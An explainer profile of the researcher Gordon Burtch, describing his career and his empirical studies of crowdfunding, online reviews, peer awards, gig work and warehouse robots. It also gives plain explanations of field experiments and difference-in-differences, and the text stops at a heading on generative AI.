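# Gordon Burtch: career and research on online platforms, gig work and generative AI

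## Who is Gordon Burtch, and what path led him to Boston University?

Gordon Burtch is a professor at Boston University's Questrom School of Business. His field is information systems, which studies how people, firms and markets use computing technology. Most of his research examines why people contribute money, writing or labor to online platforms, and how a platform's arrival affects the surrounding economy. He first became known for studying crowdfunding, in which many people online each give a project a usually small sum. He later studied the gig economy, in which people find paid work task by task through platforms such as Uber. More recently, he has measured how the release of ChatGPT affected websites where volunteers answer one another's questions, such as the programmers' site Stack Overflow.

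On his faculty profile, Boston University's *Gordon Burtch*, he describes his subject as "the economic evaluation of information systems". In practice this means putting a number on what a feature, a platform or a policy does to people's behavior, and then trying to show that the number reflects cause and effect. (Anyone searching for his papers should know that the university's publication list has some of them under "Burtch, D.")

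### From engineering to econometrics

Burtch earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from McMaster University in Canada in 2005 and an MBA there in 2007. Before his academic career, he worked as a hardware design engineer, an IT systems auditor, and a financial-services technology consultant with Accenture in Toronto, according to *Gord's bio*.

Burtch was still consulting when a casual conversation with a friend led him to consider a doctorate, he told Temple University for a January 2018 article. He thought a PhD would let him use his business experience and approach research entrepreneurially. He went to Temple's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia, where, he said, he was free to work with anyone he liked.

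Burtch took a few tries to find his subject. In 2010 he wrote a working paper with Paul Pavlou, later a senior associate dean at the school, on online auctions and the "winner's curse", the tendency for the winning bidder to have overestimated the item's value. He wrote another that year with Yili Hong and a third co-author on which capabilities help small online sellers succeed. His lasting partnership was with Sunil Wattal, who became his adviser. Through Wattal he discovered econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to estimate causes and effects from records of what people did. Most of his later work depends on it.

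Burtch tells his students "to start from the business problem first and work backwards", and crowdfunding was a large business problem in 2013. NYU Stern cited estimates that put crowdfunding that year at more than $5.1 billion, up 89% from 2012. Most campaigns still failed, as Burtch, Ghose and Wattal noted in *Crowdfunding* (2013), a report for practitioners. Burtch was still at Temple when it came out, and he received his PhD the same year.

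### Minnesota and Boston

From Temple he went to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, where he was an assistant professor from 2013 to 2018 and an associate professor from 2018 to 2021. Minnesota also named him a McKnight Presidential Fellow in 2018. Boston University's *Four Questrom Faculty Promoted To Full Professor* (2024) describes the fellowship as a university-wide honor for outstanding early-career faculty. A copy of an older profile on the course-listing site Coursalytics, *Gordon Burtch*, also lists a visiting professorship at IE Business School in Madrid from 2019.

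Questrom hired him in 2021 as the first Kelli Questrom Associate Professor and promoted him to full professor in February 2024. The promotion notice called him one of the most productive information systems researchers of his generation and credited him with helping to improve the school's online MBA. His title has changed twice since then, so university pages give different titles. An undated version of Boston University's *Gordon Burtch* page lists him as Dean's Research Scholar Professor. By March 2025 he was the Allen and Kelli Questrom Professor in Information Systems, the title he still holds and the one Boston University (2025) used when it announced his place on a list of highly cited scientists. He is also a fellow of the school's Digital Business Institute.

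### Company work and research money

Burtch has worked for technology companies alongside his university posts. While at Minnesota, he was a consulting researcher with Microsoft Research in New York, according to the Carlson School of Management's *Gordon Burtch* page. His bio lists him as a member of Meta's Central Applied Science team, and in 2022 he gave a talk at Meta about comments on social media advertisements.

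His research has drawn more than $2 million in grants. The funders include the US National Science Foundation, the European Commission, the 3M Foundation, the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation (which supports work on entrepreneurship), Adobe and Facebook Research (part of what is now Meta).

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, has funded Burtch and given him a role, and it is the kind of company he studies. Such ties are fairly common in his field. Researchers who want to change what users of a live service see often need the owner's permission, and companies hold the best records of user behavior. The risk is that companies grant access more readily for some research questions than for others. Boston University gives only his total funding and the funders' names, so readers have to check the paper itself to see who funded a particular result.

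### Editorial posts and honors

The rest of Burtch's record involves two scholarly societies. The Association for Information Systems (AIS) is the discipline's international society. The Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS) is a larger society for people who apply mathematics and data to management. It publishes *Management Science* and *Information Systems Research*, two of the journals where he publishes most often. He is an associate editor of both journals, so he finds referees for submitted papers and advises on whether to accept them.

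He co-chaired the Workshop on Information Systems and Economics in 2016 and 2019, and has twice co-chaired the Symposium on Statistical Challenges in eCommerce Research. Both meetings focus on quantitative, economics-oriented research in the field. In 2017 he chaired a track at the International Conference on Information Systems, the AIS's main annual meeting.

His first major prize was the 2014 best paper award of *Information Systems Research*, which is given annually, according to INFORMS's *ISR Best Published Paper Award* page. *An Empirical Examination of the Antecedents and Consequences of Contribution Patterns*, a 2013 crowdfunding study by Burtch, Ghose and Wattal, almost certainly won it. Wattal's CV, on Temple University's website, lists the same prize for the same year, and Burtch's publication list shows no other article in that journal up to 2014.

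Burtch then won two early-career awards in 2017. One came from the AIS, which chose five people worldwide that year, according to Temple University. The other, named after the scholar Sandra A. Slaughter, came from the Information Systems Society within INFORMS. In *ISS Sandra A. Slaughter Early Career Award*, INFORMS describes the award as reserved for people "on a path towards making outstanding intellectual contributions" to the discipline and lists four winners for 2017.

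*Information Systems Research* also named him best reviewer in 2016, according to Temple University's *Gordon Burtch, PhD* page, and best associate editor in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Boston University's *Gordon Burtch* (2024) record lists two *Management Science* awards, in 2020 and 2025, for the best paper of the previous three years. It also lists him as a Distinguished Member of the AIS, a title he received in 2021.

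Burtch has also done more technical work. INFORMS's *Gordon Burtch* entry lists a 2022 best paper award for "EnsembleIV", a paper on a statistical method. It belongs to a series, written with Mochen Yang, Gediminas Adomavicius and others, that proposes ways to correct for errors made when a program labels data, a common problem in research on large platforms. Suppose a researcher has a program label a million reviews as friendly or hostile and then tests whether friendly reviews raise sales. The program will mislabel some reviews, and those errors carry over into the estimate, often making a real effect look smaller than it is.

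### Co-authors and subjects

Burtch rarely publishes alone, and his co-authors tend to vary by subject. He wrote four journal articles on crowdfunding between 2013 and 2016 with Wattal and with Anindya Ghose of New York University's Stern School of Business. Yili Hong, his co-author since 2010, and Ni Huang have worked with him on online reviews, freelance marketplaces and what motivates people to post. He usually studies technology's offline effects with Brad Greenwood. Their work includes a study of Uber and new businesses, written with Seth Carnahan, and another of robots and injuries in warehouses. Dokyun Lee, a Questrom colleague who now holds the associate professorship that Burtch previously held, worked with him on the awards Reddit users give each other and then on generative AI. Greenwood, Hong, Huang and Lee all went on to win the Slaughter award themselves between 2018 and 2023.

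In 2018 Burtch told Temple that he hoped to do more research for the public good, such as on volunteering and donations. Some of his recent studies go well beyond those subjects. He has examined body-worn cameras and racially biased reporting in New York policing with Greenwood and others, and has given talks on gunshot detectors in Chicago and gender bias in property taxes. He has also studied abortion restrictions, and reported in Boston University's *Infant mortality rises in states with restrictive abortion laws* that infant deaths rose in states that tightened their laws after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022.

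### Two ways of measuring an effect

In much of this work, a simple comparison would mix the effect of the technology with differences that already existed. People who use a feature differ from those who don't, as do cities that get a new service early from those that get it later. Burtch relies mainly on two methods to separate the technology's effect from these differences.

A field experiment randomly assigns real users of a working service to different conditions. Boston University's *Gordon Burtch* research summary describes one that he and his co-authors ran on a dating platform, where a small group of popular users received far more requests than the rest. The researchers showed randomly chosen users how many requests a potential match had recently received, and attention then spread more evenly across the platform. Because the choice was random, those who saw the number and those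 who didn't should have been alike on average in age, looks, persistence and everything else. Seeing the number is therefore the likely reason for any difference in their behavior larger than chance would produce.

Random assignment still leaves some problems. A result from one dating service may not apply to another, or to the same service five years later. Users also affect one another. If someone who sees the number decides not to write to a popular person, the popular person has more time for others, including users who never saw the number. The treatment then also affects the comparison group, so the simple difference between the two groups no longer measures the whole effect.

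Researchers often can't run an experiment because they can't, for instance, randomly choose which cities Uber enters. They can instead use difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In a hypothetical example, a food-delivery app launches in Town A but not in Town B, and a researcher counts restaurant jobs in both towns a year before and a year after the launch.

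| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (app arrives) | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Town B (no app) | 180 | 190 | +10 |

Looking only at Town A, the researcher would credit the app with 30 jobs. But Town B gained 10 without it, perhaps because the whole region was doing well. Looking only at the "after" column would suggest 40 jobs, which ignores the fact that Town A started out 20 ahead. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

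(230 − 200) − (190 − 180) = 20 jobs.

This estimate assumes that Town A would also have gained 10 jobs without the app, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether the two towns gained and lost jobs in step for several years before the launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable. If Town A was already pulling ahead, the company may have chosen it for that reason, and some of the 20 jobs would have come anyway. The estimate also changes slightly if the comparison uses percentages instead of job counts. Town B grew by about 5.6%, and the same percentage growth would have taken Town A to 211 jobs, which leaves 19 for the app.

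Actual studies use dozens or hundreds of places and many months. They do the subtraction with a regression, a statistical technique that here accounts for each place's starting level and for the ups and downs that all places share each month. Services usually reach different cities at different times, so a single regional boom is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the service. But this staggered timing can also distort the estimate, because the simplest regressions use cities that got the service early as part of the comparison for cities that got it late. If the effect is still growing in the early cities, the regression subtracts that growth from the late cities' gains as if it were the normal trend, and the estimate can come out too small or even with the wrong sign.

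## What makes people give money or effort online?

Burtch's first well-known study, *An Empirical Examination of the Antecedents and Consequences of Investment Patterns* (Burtch, Ghose and Wattal, 2013), tracked daily contributions to story ideas on a crowdfunding site for journalism. (The journal version has "Contribution" in place of "Investment" in its title.) The site opened in San Francisco in November 2008. A journalist posted a pitch with a budget, anyone could give any amount, and the finished story was free for everyone to read online. Each pitch page listed who had given, how much and when. The researchers wanted to know how this list affected the next person considering giving.

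### Do other people's gifts replace mine or encourage mine?

Economists call something like a free news story a public good, because people can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it. They have two rival kinds of model for why anyone pays. In substitution models, donors mainly want the story to exist, so they give less when other people's donations make their own less necessary (crowding out). In reinforcement models, donors care about doing their fair share or fitting in, so they give more when they see others giving (crowding in). Earlier research on file-sharing networks had found both patterns. Some users took files and shared nothing, while others shared more when they got more out of the network.

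Burtch and his co-authors thought visitors would notice how fast a pitch had raised money as well as how much, so they measured dollars per unit of time. If two pitches have each raised $300, one in 30 days and the other in 10, the first has brought in $10 a day and the second $30. Visitors can work this out from the page.

They analyzed 100 pitches that completed their funding, which raised $66,016 from 4,353 contributors over about 17 months. When a pitch's past pace was 1% higher, it took in 0.31% less on a given day, after adjusting for page views, the remaining budget and other factors. At face value, the fast pitch in the example would take in about 29% less that day than the slow one if the two were otherwise alike. Burtch and colleagues called this partial crowding out, since later donors cut back by less than others had put in. They also found some momentum, with 1% more money on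 one day going with 0.29% more on the next.

This evidence is observational, so it's weaker than experimental evidence. A pitch that gets lucky in its first week will probably slow down afterwards even if nobody looks at the running total. The researchers got similar results when they controlled for how long a pitch had been up, and when they used older contributions to predict its recent pace. These checks help, but the pace still wasn't random. The study also measured each pitch's daily total, so a drop could mean fewer donors or smaller gifts.

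The second half of the study followed the stories after publication. Stories that had taken longer to fund got more readers. In the February 2012 draft, the researchers suggested that quickly funded pitches had received too little scrutiny and made for weaker stories. In the published article, Burtch and colleagues emphasized exposure instead. The more attention a pitch got while it was raising money, the more people read the story. They took this as a sign that crowdfunding also works as marketing. That may be true, but a topic that many people care about would attract visitors to the pitch and readers to the story even if crowdfunding had no marketing effect.

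A much larger French study suggests that journalism is unusual. Bernard and Gazel (2025), in *In or out?*, analyzed 926,515 contributions to 16,498 projects on Ulule, a general crowdfunding site where backers usually get a reward such as a copy of the product. Out of 14 categories, only "publishing and journalism" showed crowding out, and journalism projects accounted for most of it. There, doubling the money already raised went with gifts about 2% smaller. In the games category it went with gifts about 5% larger, perhaps because game makers often add rewards as the total climbs. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.31%, because Bernard and Gazel looked at the size of individual gifts and the total raised so far, not daily takings and pace.)

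Bernard and Gazel think the difference depends on whether people who don't pay can enjoy the result, as they can with a free article but not with a board game that only backers receive. Consistent with this, they found more crowding in for projects that made physical products or put on local events. However, the three categories they rated as easiest to enjoy without paying were sports, charity, and childhood and education, and none of those showed crowding out. They also found the most crowding in among projects whose backers all lived nearby. Part of that could reflect popularity, because a project with more backers is more likely to have one who lives far away. The most "global" quarter of projects averaged 112 gifts, and the most local quarter averaged 19.

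### The privacy experiment

Burtch, Ghose and Wattal's next big crowdfunding study was *The Hidden Cost of Accommodating Crowdfunder Privacy Preferences* (2014), which appeared in *Management Science* in 2015. They worked with one of the world's largest crowdfunding platforms, which had more than a million users, and were able to change the site itself.

The platform let donors hide their name or the amount from other visitors, but not both, and the campaign's organizer always saw both. It normally asked about this just before payment. For 14 days, it asked a randomly chosen group after payment instead. The sample was the 128,701 visitors who started the contribution process, and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

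A question about who can see a gift could have encouraged or discouraged giving. Without it, people who care about privacy might leave because they see no way to hide. But the question might also worry people who hadn't thought about privacy.

More people gave when the privacy question came later. In the abstract, the researchers report "a 4.9% increase in the probability of contribution", but they mean percentage points. Their estimate is 0.049 on a scale from 0 (nobody gives) to 1 (everybody gives). Since 25.9% of visitors gave under the old arrangement, the number of givers rose by about 19%. Pacific Standard's *Upfront Privacy Options Don’t Encourage Crowdfunding* reported that about 5% more people gave, which makes the effect sound much smaller than it was.

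Those who gave also gave $5.81 less on average, after adjustment for the campaign, the date, the donor's device and so on. The unadjusted numbers show how the two effects combine:

| | Asked before paying | Asked after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 66,369 | 62,332 |
| Givers | 17,222 | 20,106 |
| Share who gave | 25.9% | 32.3% |
| Average gift | $89.34 | $85.94 |
| Raised per visitor | $23.18 | $27.72 |

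The last row is the number of givers times the average gift, divided by the number of visitors. For the group asked first, that is 17,222 × $89.34 ÷ 66,369 = $23.18. Asking later raised $4.54 more per visitor, or about 20%, and $3.55 more with the adjustments.

In a randomized experiment, adjustments like these shouldn't matter much, but here they cut the estimated increase in giving from about 6.3 points to 4.9. The two groups also differ in size by about 4,000 people. If the platform meant to split visitors evenly, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the assignment may not have been perfectly random. I don't expect this to reverse the result, but it makes the size of the increase less certain.

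The average gift fell because unusually large and unusually small gifts both became rarer, especially the large ones. Burtch and colleagues argue that donors felt more exposed when the option to hide information came only after payment, so they moved toward a typical amount. People who give a lot may fear that other campaigns will start asking them for money, and people who give very little may fear looking stingy. Gifts in the top 1% were about 15 percentage points more likely than ordinary gifts to have something hidden, and gifts in the bottom 1% were about 7.5 points more likely. Donors also used the option much less when it came after payment, in 21% of gifts compared with 47%.

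This explanation is plausible, but visitors typed in an amount before the point where the privacy question normally appeared, so the question could change a gift only if they went back and edited it or already knew about the option from an earlier visit. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because it was about $8 among people who had joined within the previous day. Alternatively, the early question may have driven away people who were about to give modest sums. Asking later would have kept them, and their gifts would have lowered the average even if nobody changed how much they gave. Random assignment makes the two groups of visitors alike, but the people who gave in each group may still differ. The gain per visitor doesn't have this problem, since it counts everyone.

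The researchers also checked whether a shorter payment form could explain the extra givers. People asked later didn't finish noticeably faster, and the effect was smaller on phones, where a simpler form should help most. The effect was roughly 13 points for campaigns about politics, religion, education and the environment, compared with 4 for other topics, which fits the idea that the question itself made people nervous.

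The platform made the new order permanent, which was good for fundraising but not necessarily for donors. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that some people who backed out after the privacy question may have been right to do so, and the new design removes the prompt that would have made them reconsider.

Burtch has also used observational data to study crowdfunding for people in need. Boston University lists a 2014 article with Ghose and Wattal that used data from Kiva, a site where people make small loans to borrowers around the world, to study how cultural differences and geography affect online lending. A 2019 article with Chan, subtitled "Evidence of a Digital Divide", examined the relationship between medical crowdfunding and personal bankruptcy in the United States.

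### Getting people to write reviews

Online shops depend on customers to write reviews, but most don't write any. *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (Burtch, Hong and colleagues, 2018) compared paying customers to write reviews with telling them how many other people had written one, information that psychologists call a social norm.

In their field experiment, the researchers randomly split 2,000 customers of a Chinese online children's clothing store into five groups of about 400. Four of the groups got a text message after their purchase. The coupon was worth ¥10 (about $1.50), and customers could claim it with a review of any length.

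| Text message | Reviews written | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4% |
| Simple request | 27 | 7% |
| Request and coupon | 73 | 18% |
| Request and "3,786 other buyers" wrote reviews last month | 41 | 10% |
| Request, coupon and number of other reviewers | 70 | 18% |

Money clearly got more people to write reviews. The social norm may have helped a little, but the difference between 41 reviews and 27 could be chance. The norm did increase length. Customers who heard about other reviewers wrote reviews almost 50% longer than customers who got the simple request, and adding the coupon didn't undo this. The combined message therefore produced the most text overall. But reviews across the experiment averaged 13 Chinese characters, so "50% longer" means only a few more words.

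The researchers suspected that payment makes people see a review as a job to finish with as little effort as possible, while the norm gives them another reason to write. But the coupon might also attract people who were never going to write much. The average gift in the privacy experiment has the same problem, because review length can only be measured for people who write a review.

They tried to separate the two explanations in a second experiment, with about 1,200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers asked the workers for feedback on a survey they had filled in, and offered some of them four cents for it. Payment again brought in more responses (95, compared with 66 for a simple request). The norm alone brought in only 69, but led to longer comments than payment did. Two other groups got both messages, then a reminder of either the money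 or the norm after they had agreed to take part. Any difference between these two groups should come from motivation, since the reminder arrived too late to affect who took part. Feedback was somewhat shorter after the money reminder, but on most of the tests the difference could have been chance. Burtch and colleagues describe the results as "by no means clear-cut".

Their third piece of evidence is an observational study of 90,764 Amazon reviews. People wrote about 6% less when the seller had given them a discount for reviewing, and rated the product 0.03 stars higher. The comparison adjusts for the reviewer and the product, so the difference in length isn't just due to discounts attracting people who write less. The researchers thought this justified regulators' suspicion of paid reviews, but the shift in ratings is tiny and reviewers chose which discounts to accept.

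### Awards from strangers

On Reddit, a discussion site, users could thank someone for a post by buying it a "Gold Award", anonymously if they wished. For *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022), Burtch, Qinglai He, Hong and Lee bought these awards and, over two months, gave them to posts by 905 randomly chosen users who had shared their own creative writing. Recipients of such an award don't know who gave it to them or why, as Burtch pointed out in Bauer College of Business' *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021).

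After receiving a peer award, users posted more often and at greater length than similar users who got no award, and newcomers responded most. The size of the increase in length is less clear. Burtch, He and colleagues (2020) reported 95.3% in an early conference version, *Peer recognition increases user content generation but reduces content novelty*, while *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty*, a 2019 working paper, reported about 40%. Both versions reported a 6.6% increase in the chance of posting again.

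Recipients' new writing resembled the piece that had won the award, as if they had learned what people liked and stuck with it. For this reason, the researchers at first called awards a "double-edged sword". They were more positive in the published article because the biggest increase came from newcomers, whose writing tends to be more original. The site could therefore have more original writing overall even if each winner experimented less.

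Awards don't always make people repeat themselves. In *Novelty in Content Creation*, a randomized experiment on a network for sharing digital art, creators who received recognition went on to make work that was more novel than both the awarded piece and their earlier work. Artists may respond differently from writers, or the two measures of novelty may not capture the same thing, since one compares texts and the other uses software to compare images. Reddit later dropped Gold, in September 2023, and brought awards back in May 2024, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024).

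### What volunteers get out of it

Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, lets its communities elect unpaid moderators to run the sites. Forderer and Burtch (2025), in *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership*, asked whether being a moderator helps people's careers. They collected the job histories of IT professionals who stood for election between 2010 and 2020.

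The study is observational because nobody could assign these positions at random. Comparing moderators with ordinary users would be misleading, because people who run for office are probably more ambitious. Forderer and Burtch therefore used difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity, the second of which focuses on close elections. Someone who narrowly wins is probably much like someone who narrowly loses, so if their careers then diverge, the position is a likely reason.

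*Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership* reports that, by both methods, becoming a moderator raised the chance of changing jobs within two years by between 4.7 and 12.3 percentage points. The researchers also found evidence of higher salaries, which matters because a new job isn't always a better one. They think moderators benefit from the contacts they make and from having a visible sign of their ability.

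The result doesn't show that people become moderators for the career benefits, and it may not apply to the much larger number of users who only answer questions. The elections also took place before ChatGPT came out and activity on Stack Overflow fell, so employers may value the position differently today.

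## What do platforms and machines do to work?

When Uber reaches a city, many people can earn money by driving whenever they like. Some of them might otherwise have started a venture. In *Can You Gig It?* (2018), Burtch, Seth Carnahan and Brad Greenwood asked whether Uber's arrival leads to more or fewer new local ventures.

### Why it could go either way

Starting a venture takes time and money, and a job with fixed hours can leave little of either. A driver can work at night for income and spend the day on the venture. In slides on a working version of the study, Burtch, Carnahan and Greenwood (2016) cited earlier research showing that entrepreneurship jumps when prestigious universities are on break, which suggests that free time matters.

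But many people start ventures because they can't find a good job. Their opportunity cost is low, meaning they give up little by working for themselves. Uber raises that cost by offering them a better wage than they could otherwise get, so some may drive instead.

Greenwood said on the US radio network NPR that he had expected ventures to increase (Vedantam, *Gig Economy Reduces Lower Quality Entrepreneurial Activity, Study Shows*, 2016).

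### Campaigns and self-employment

Uber X, the service in which people drive their own cars, reached different places at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare places it had entered with places it hadn't. The working version of the paper covered 172 areas of the United States over 21 months between 2013 and 2015.

They first measured entrepreneurship by counting new Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns. Carnahan explained in the University of Michigan's *Gig economy* that Kickstarter activity responds to changes faster than patents or company foundings. Kickstarter also shows how much money each project attracted. But a campaign may fund an album or a board game rather than a business, and someone who stops using Kickstarter may still be starting projects elsewhere.

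Reviewers at *Management Science* requested a second measure and suggested asking Uber drivers directly. The published study therefore also uses a survey of gig workers and self-employment figures from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households.

### The drop

In the working version, campaign launches were about 14% lower a year after Uber X arrived. The published abstract gives no percentage but reports a significant fall in both launches and self-employment. The fall was mainly among unsuccessful campaigns and unincorporated ventures, which have no legal company separate from their owners. The gig workers' survey answers were consistent with this, although an interim abstract, reposted in Job Market Monitor's *Gig-Economy and Entrepreneurial Activity* (2019), described the survey as "small scale".

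The researchers estimate a total loss of about 1,450 campaigns, with combined funding goals of $7.5 million. The average goal was about $5,200, so these were mostly small projects. The loss equals only about 2% of the more than 75,000 campaigns in the data, partly because many areas had Uber X only briefly or not at all.

The timing of the drop depends on the statistical model. The 14% comes from a model of the number of campaigns, in which areas with many campaigns have the most influence. The researchers also modeled the logarithm of that number, which gives small and large areas equal influence, and found no clear change after one year and a clear fall only after two. One possible reason is that the drop began in the big cities. The two-year estimates depend entirely on the places that Uber X reached first.

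Uber chooses which areas to enter, so the researchers checked whether local conditions could explain the result. The result remained when they adjusted for employment and wages, and when they compared only areas with similar populations and pay. They also assigned Uber's presence at random 1,000 times and reran the analysis. The actual estimate was about four times as far from zero as a typical estimate from those random assignments.

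They then repeated the study with Postmates, a delivery service whose couriers needed only a bicycle. If people were giving up ventures for work that was easy to get, Postmates should have had a larger effect than Uber X, which required a car in good condition. Launches fell within about three months of Postmates' arrival. The University of Michigan called the results "nearly identical" to those for Uber X, but the researchers' slides describe the Postmates effect as significantly larger. The published abstract covers only Uber X.

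### Were the lost ventures weak ones?

Burtch thought so. "The entry of gig economy jobs leads to the exit of low-quality ventures," he said in Smith School of Business' *Gigs and the Entrepreneurial Itch*. The evidence from Kickstarter is less clear than that. The working version sorted campaigns by how much of their goal they raised. Converted to percentages, its estimates for one year after Uber X's arrival look like this:

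| Share of goal raised | Change in launches | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −23% | −40% to −1% |
| Some, but under 100% | −11% | −22% to +2% |
| 100% to 199% | −10% | −21% to +2% |
| 200% or more | −4% | −28% to +27% |

The number of campaigns that raised nothing fell the most, but the number that reached their goal fell about as much as the number that raised some money and missed it. For the most successful campaigns, the range of estimates is so wide that their number could have fallen as much as the number that raised nothing. The data fit Burtch's interpretation but don't rule out a loss of good projects.

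Total pledges didn't clearly change after Uber X arrived, which gives his argument some further support. If many strong campaigns had disappeared, pledges would probably have dropped. The result is also evidence against the alternative explanation that Uber X happened to arrive in places where backers were running out of money.

Incorporation is a rougher measure of quality. Someone who sets up a company may be planning to grow, but many good electricians and designers never set one up.

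Burtch also argued that removing weak projects helps money go to better ones. That benefit is probably small, because Kickstarter pays out only when a campaign reaches its goal, so failed campaigns take up backers' attention but never get their money. The benefit to people who gave up their projects could be larger, if driving paid them better.

### The opposite result

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *Launching with a Parachute*, used the same kind of comparison and found that ride-hailing increased entrepreneurship. After Uber or Lyft arrived in a city, the number of new businesses that incorporated and registered with a state rose by 4–6%. Government-backed lending to newly registered businesses rose by a similar amount, and Google searches for phrases such as "how to start a business" rose by about 7%.

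Their much larger sample covered 2,959 cities from 2010 to 2016, of which 1,193 had ride-hailing by the end, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How the Gig Economy Supports Entrepreneurial Activity* (2021).

The "parachute" in the title is the chance to drive for money if the business struggles or fails. Barrios and colleagues reasoned that this should matter most where people have little to fall back on. Registrations rose more in cities with lower incomes and in cities with less predictable past wage growth. Average wages didn't rise after ride-hailing arrived, so a local boom is less likely to explain the increase.

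They explain the conflict by noting that the two studies counted different things. A person doing odd jobs might switch to driving, while someone planning a company might register it. Self-employment would then fall as incorporations rose. Barrios and colleagues add that many drivers say they work for Uber and don't report themselves as self-employed, though legally they are. If so, some of the fall in self-employment is only a change in how people describe their work.

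This could account for much of the disagreement over self-employment. It can't explain the Kickstarter result, because the number of campaigns doesn't depend on how creators describe their jobs. Either Uber X really led people to launch fewer projects, or Kickstarter declined in those cities for some other reason. For example, it may have been losing its novelty faster in the big cities that got Uber X early. Barrios and colleagues allowed for each city having its own long-run trend, but the main model in the working version of Burtch's paper didn't. His team checked the quarters before Uber X arrived and mostly found no difference, but that check would have missed a slowdown that began later.

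Tax records cast doubt on the explanation that gig work mainly draws people away from small, informal businesses. If it did, gig workers should have fewer of these businesses. Denes, Lagaras and Tsoutsoura (2024), in *Entrepreneurship and the Gig Economy*, followed individual gig workers through US tax returns from 2012 to 2021. They counted sole proprietorships, the simplest kind of unincorporated business, and left out those that existed only because of tax reporting rules. Gig workers were 1 percentage point more likely than other people to start one, which is about double the usual rate, according to NBER's *The Gig Economy and Entrepreneurship* (2025).

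People who sign up for gig work may already be more enterprising, which would exaggerate the effect. Denes and colleagues adjusted for income, age and location, then used the different dates when gig work became available in each county, and found the same 1-point effect. They also looked at businesses that people started after doing gig work. Some of those people may have put off a project so they could drive, then come back to it later. In Burtch's 21 months of data, that delay would appear only as a loss.

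These new businesses started out with 23% more revenue than those of other founders, but were about 3 percentage points less likely to survive each of the first three years. The ones that survived were more profitable. Denes and colleagues think gig workers were taking bigger risks and learning sooner whether an idea worked.

Uber seems to give people without a job something to fall back on, as both sides assume. Fos, Hamdi and colleagues (2021) found that laid-off workers with access to Uber were less likely to claim unemployment benefits or fall behind on their debts. They compared people whose cars were new enough for Uber with those whose cars were too old, before and after Uber arrived. A laid-off worker could drive for Uber instead of starting a business, or use the income to fund one.

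On balance, the later studies suggest that ride-hailing increased the number of new businesses. Burtch's result may still be right for Kickstarter campaigns, but those campaigns are a poor measure of entrepreneurship as a whole.

Burtch has also studied how ride-hailing affects travel, using the fact that it arrived in different places at different times. *Examining the Heterogeneous Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Public Transit Use* (2020), written with Babar, reports that ride-hailing reduced city bus use and increased commuter rail use, with large differences between places. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of P2P Ride-Hailing on Traffic*, Dhanorkar and Burtch (2022) studied Uber's arrival in California to find out when ride-hailing takes cars off the road by matching riders and drivers efficiently, and when it adds trips people wouldn't otherwise have made.

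### When local jobs disappear

Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2020) found in *Unemployment and Worker Participation in the Gig Economy* that when unemployment rose in an area, more people there worked on an online labor market, a site where clients hire freelancers to work remotely. These freelancers can work for clients anywhere, whereas Uber drivers need passengers nearby and can lose business in a local recession.

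A factory closing in one town shouldn't much change the amount of freelance work on offer, because most of the clients are elsewhere. So if the number of freelancers in that town rises, it is probably because more people there need the money. But the study is observational, and something else could affect both local jobs and interest in freelancing.

The pandemic was a much larger shock. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Behavior of Online Gig Workers* reports that workers on one platform supplied 23% more labor between the declaration of a national emergency and the end of April 2020. The increase shrank in May and June and was gone in July and August. Unemployment and public health restrictions explained the increase better than fear of infection did. New workers weren't the main cause, so existing workers must have been working more. This suggests that online gig work can offset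 some of a sudden loss of income, though here it did so for only a few months.

### Robots in the warehouse

Companies such as Amazon have promoted warehouse robots as a way to make work safer, because the machines take over heavy lifting and long walks. Burtch, Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran tested that claim in "Lucy and the Chocolate Factory" (2025), which Boston University lists as an article in *Industrial and Labor Relations Review*. The title refers to a scene in the 1950s sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates can't keep up with a conveyor belt.

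The researchers compared Amazon warehouses that had robots with traditional ones, using data from more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. They classed an injury as severe if the worker missed work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries included sprains and strains that might put someone on lighter duties but didn't keep them off work.

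George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than traditional warehouses. Whether total injuries rose depends on how common each kind was in traditional warehouses. For example, if a traditional warehouse had 100 severe injuries a year, a robotic one would have 40 fewer. The increase in non-severe injuries would outweigh that drop only if the traditional warehouse had more than about 52 of them a year.

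Speed probably caused the extra injuries, since they rose most at the busiest times, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those who worked with robots often found the job less tiring, and one called it "better than working at a legacy FC", meaning an older fulfillment center. But they also said the work was much more repetitive, and some had to pick two to three times as many items per hour.

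Part of the result may also reflect how injuries are classified. An injury counts as severe if the worker misses work, which depends partly on what other tasks the employer can offer. If robotic warehouses had more light jobs for people with a bad back, the same injury could count as severe in an old warehouse and non-severe in a robotic one. Severe injuries would then fall and non-severe ones would rise even if just as many people got hurt. This wouldn't easily explain why non-severe injuries rose most at peak times, so speed probably matters too, but the 40% may overstate how much safer the robots made the work.

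## What has he found about generative AI, and has it held up?

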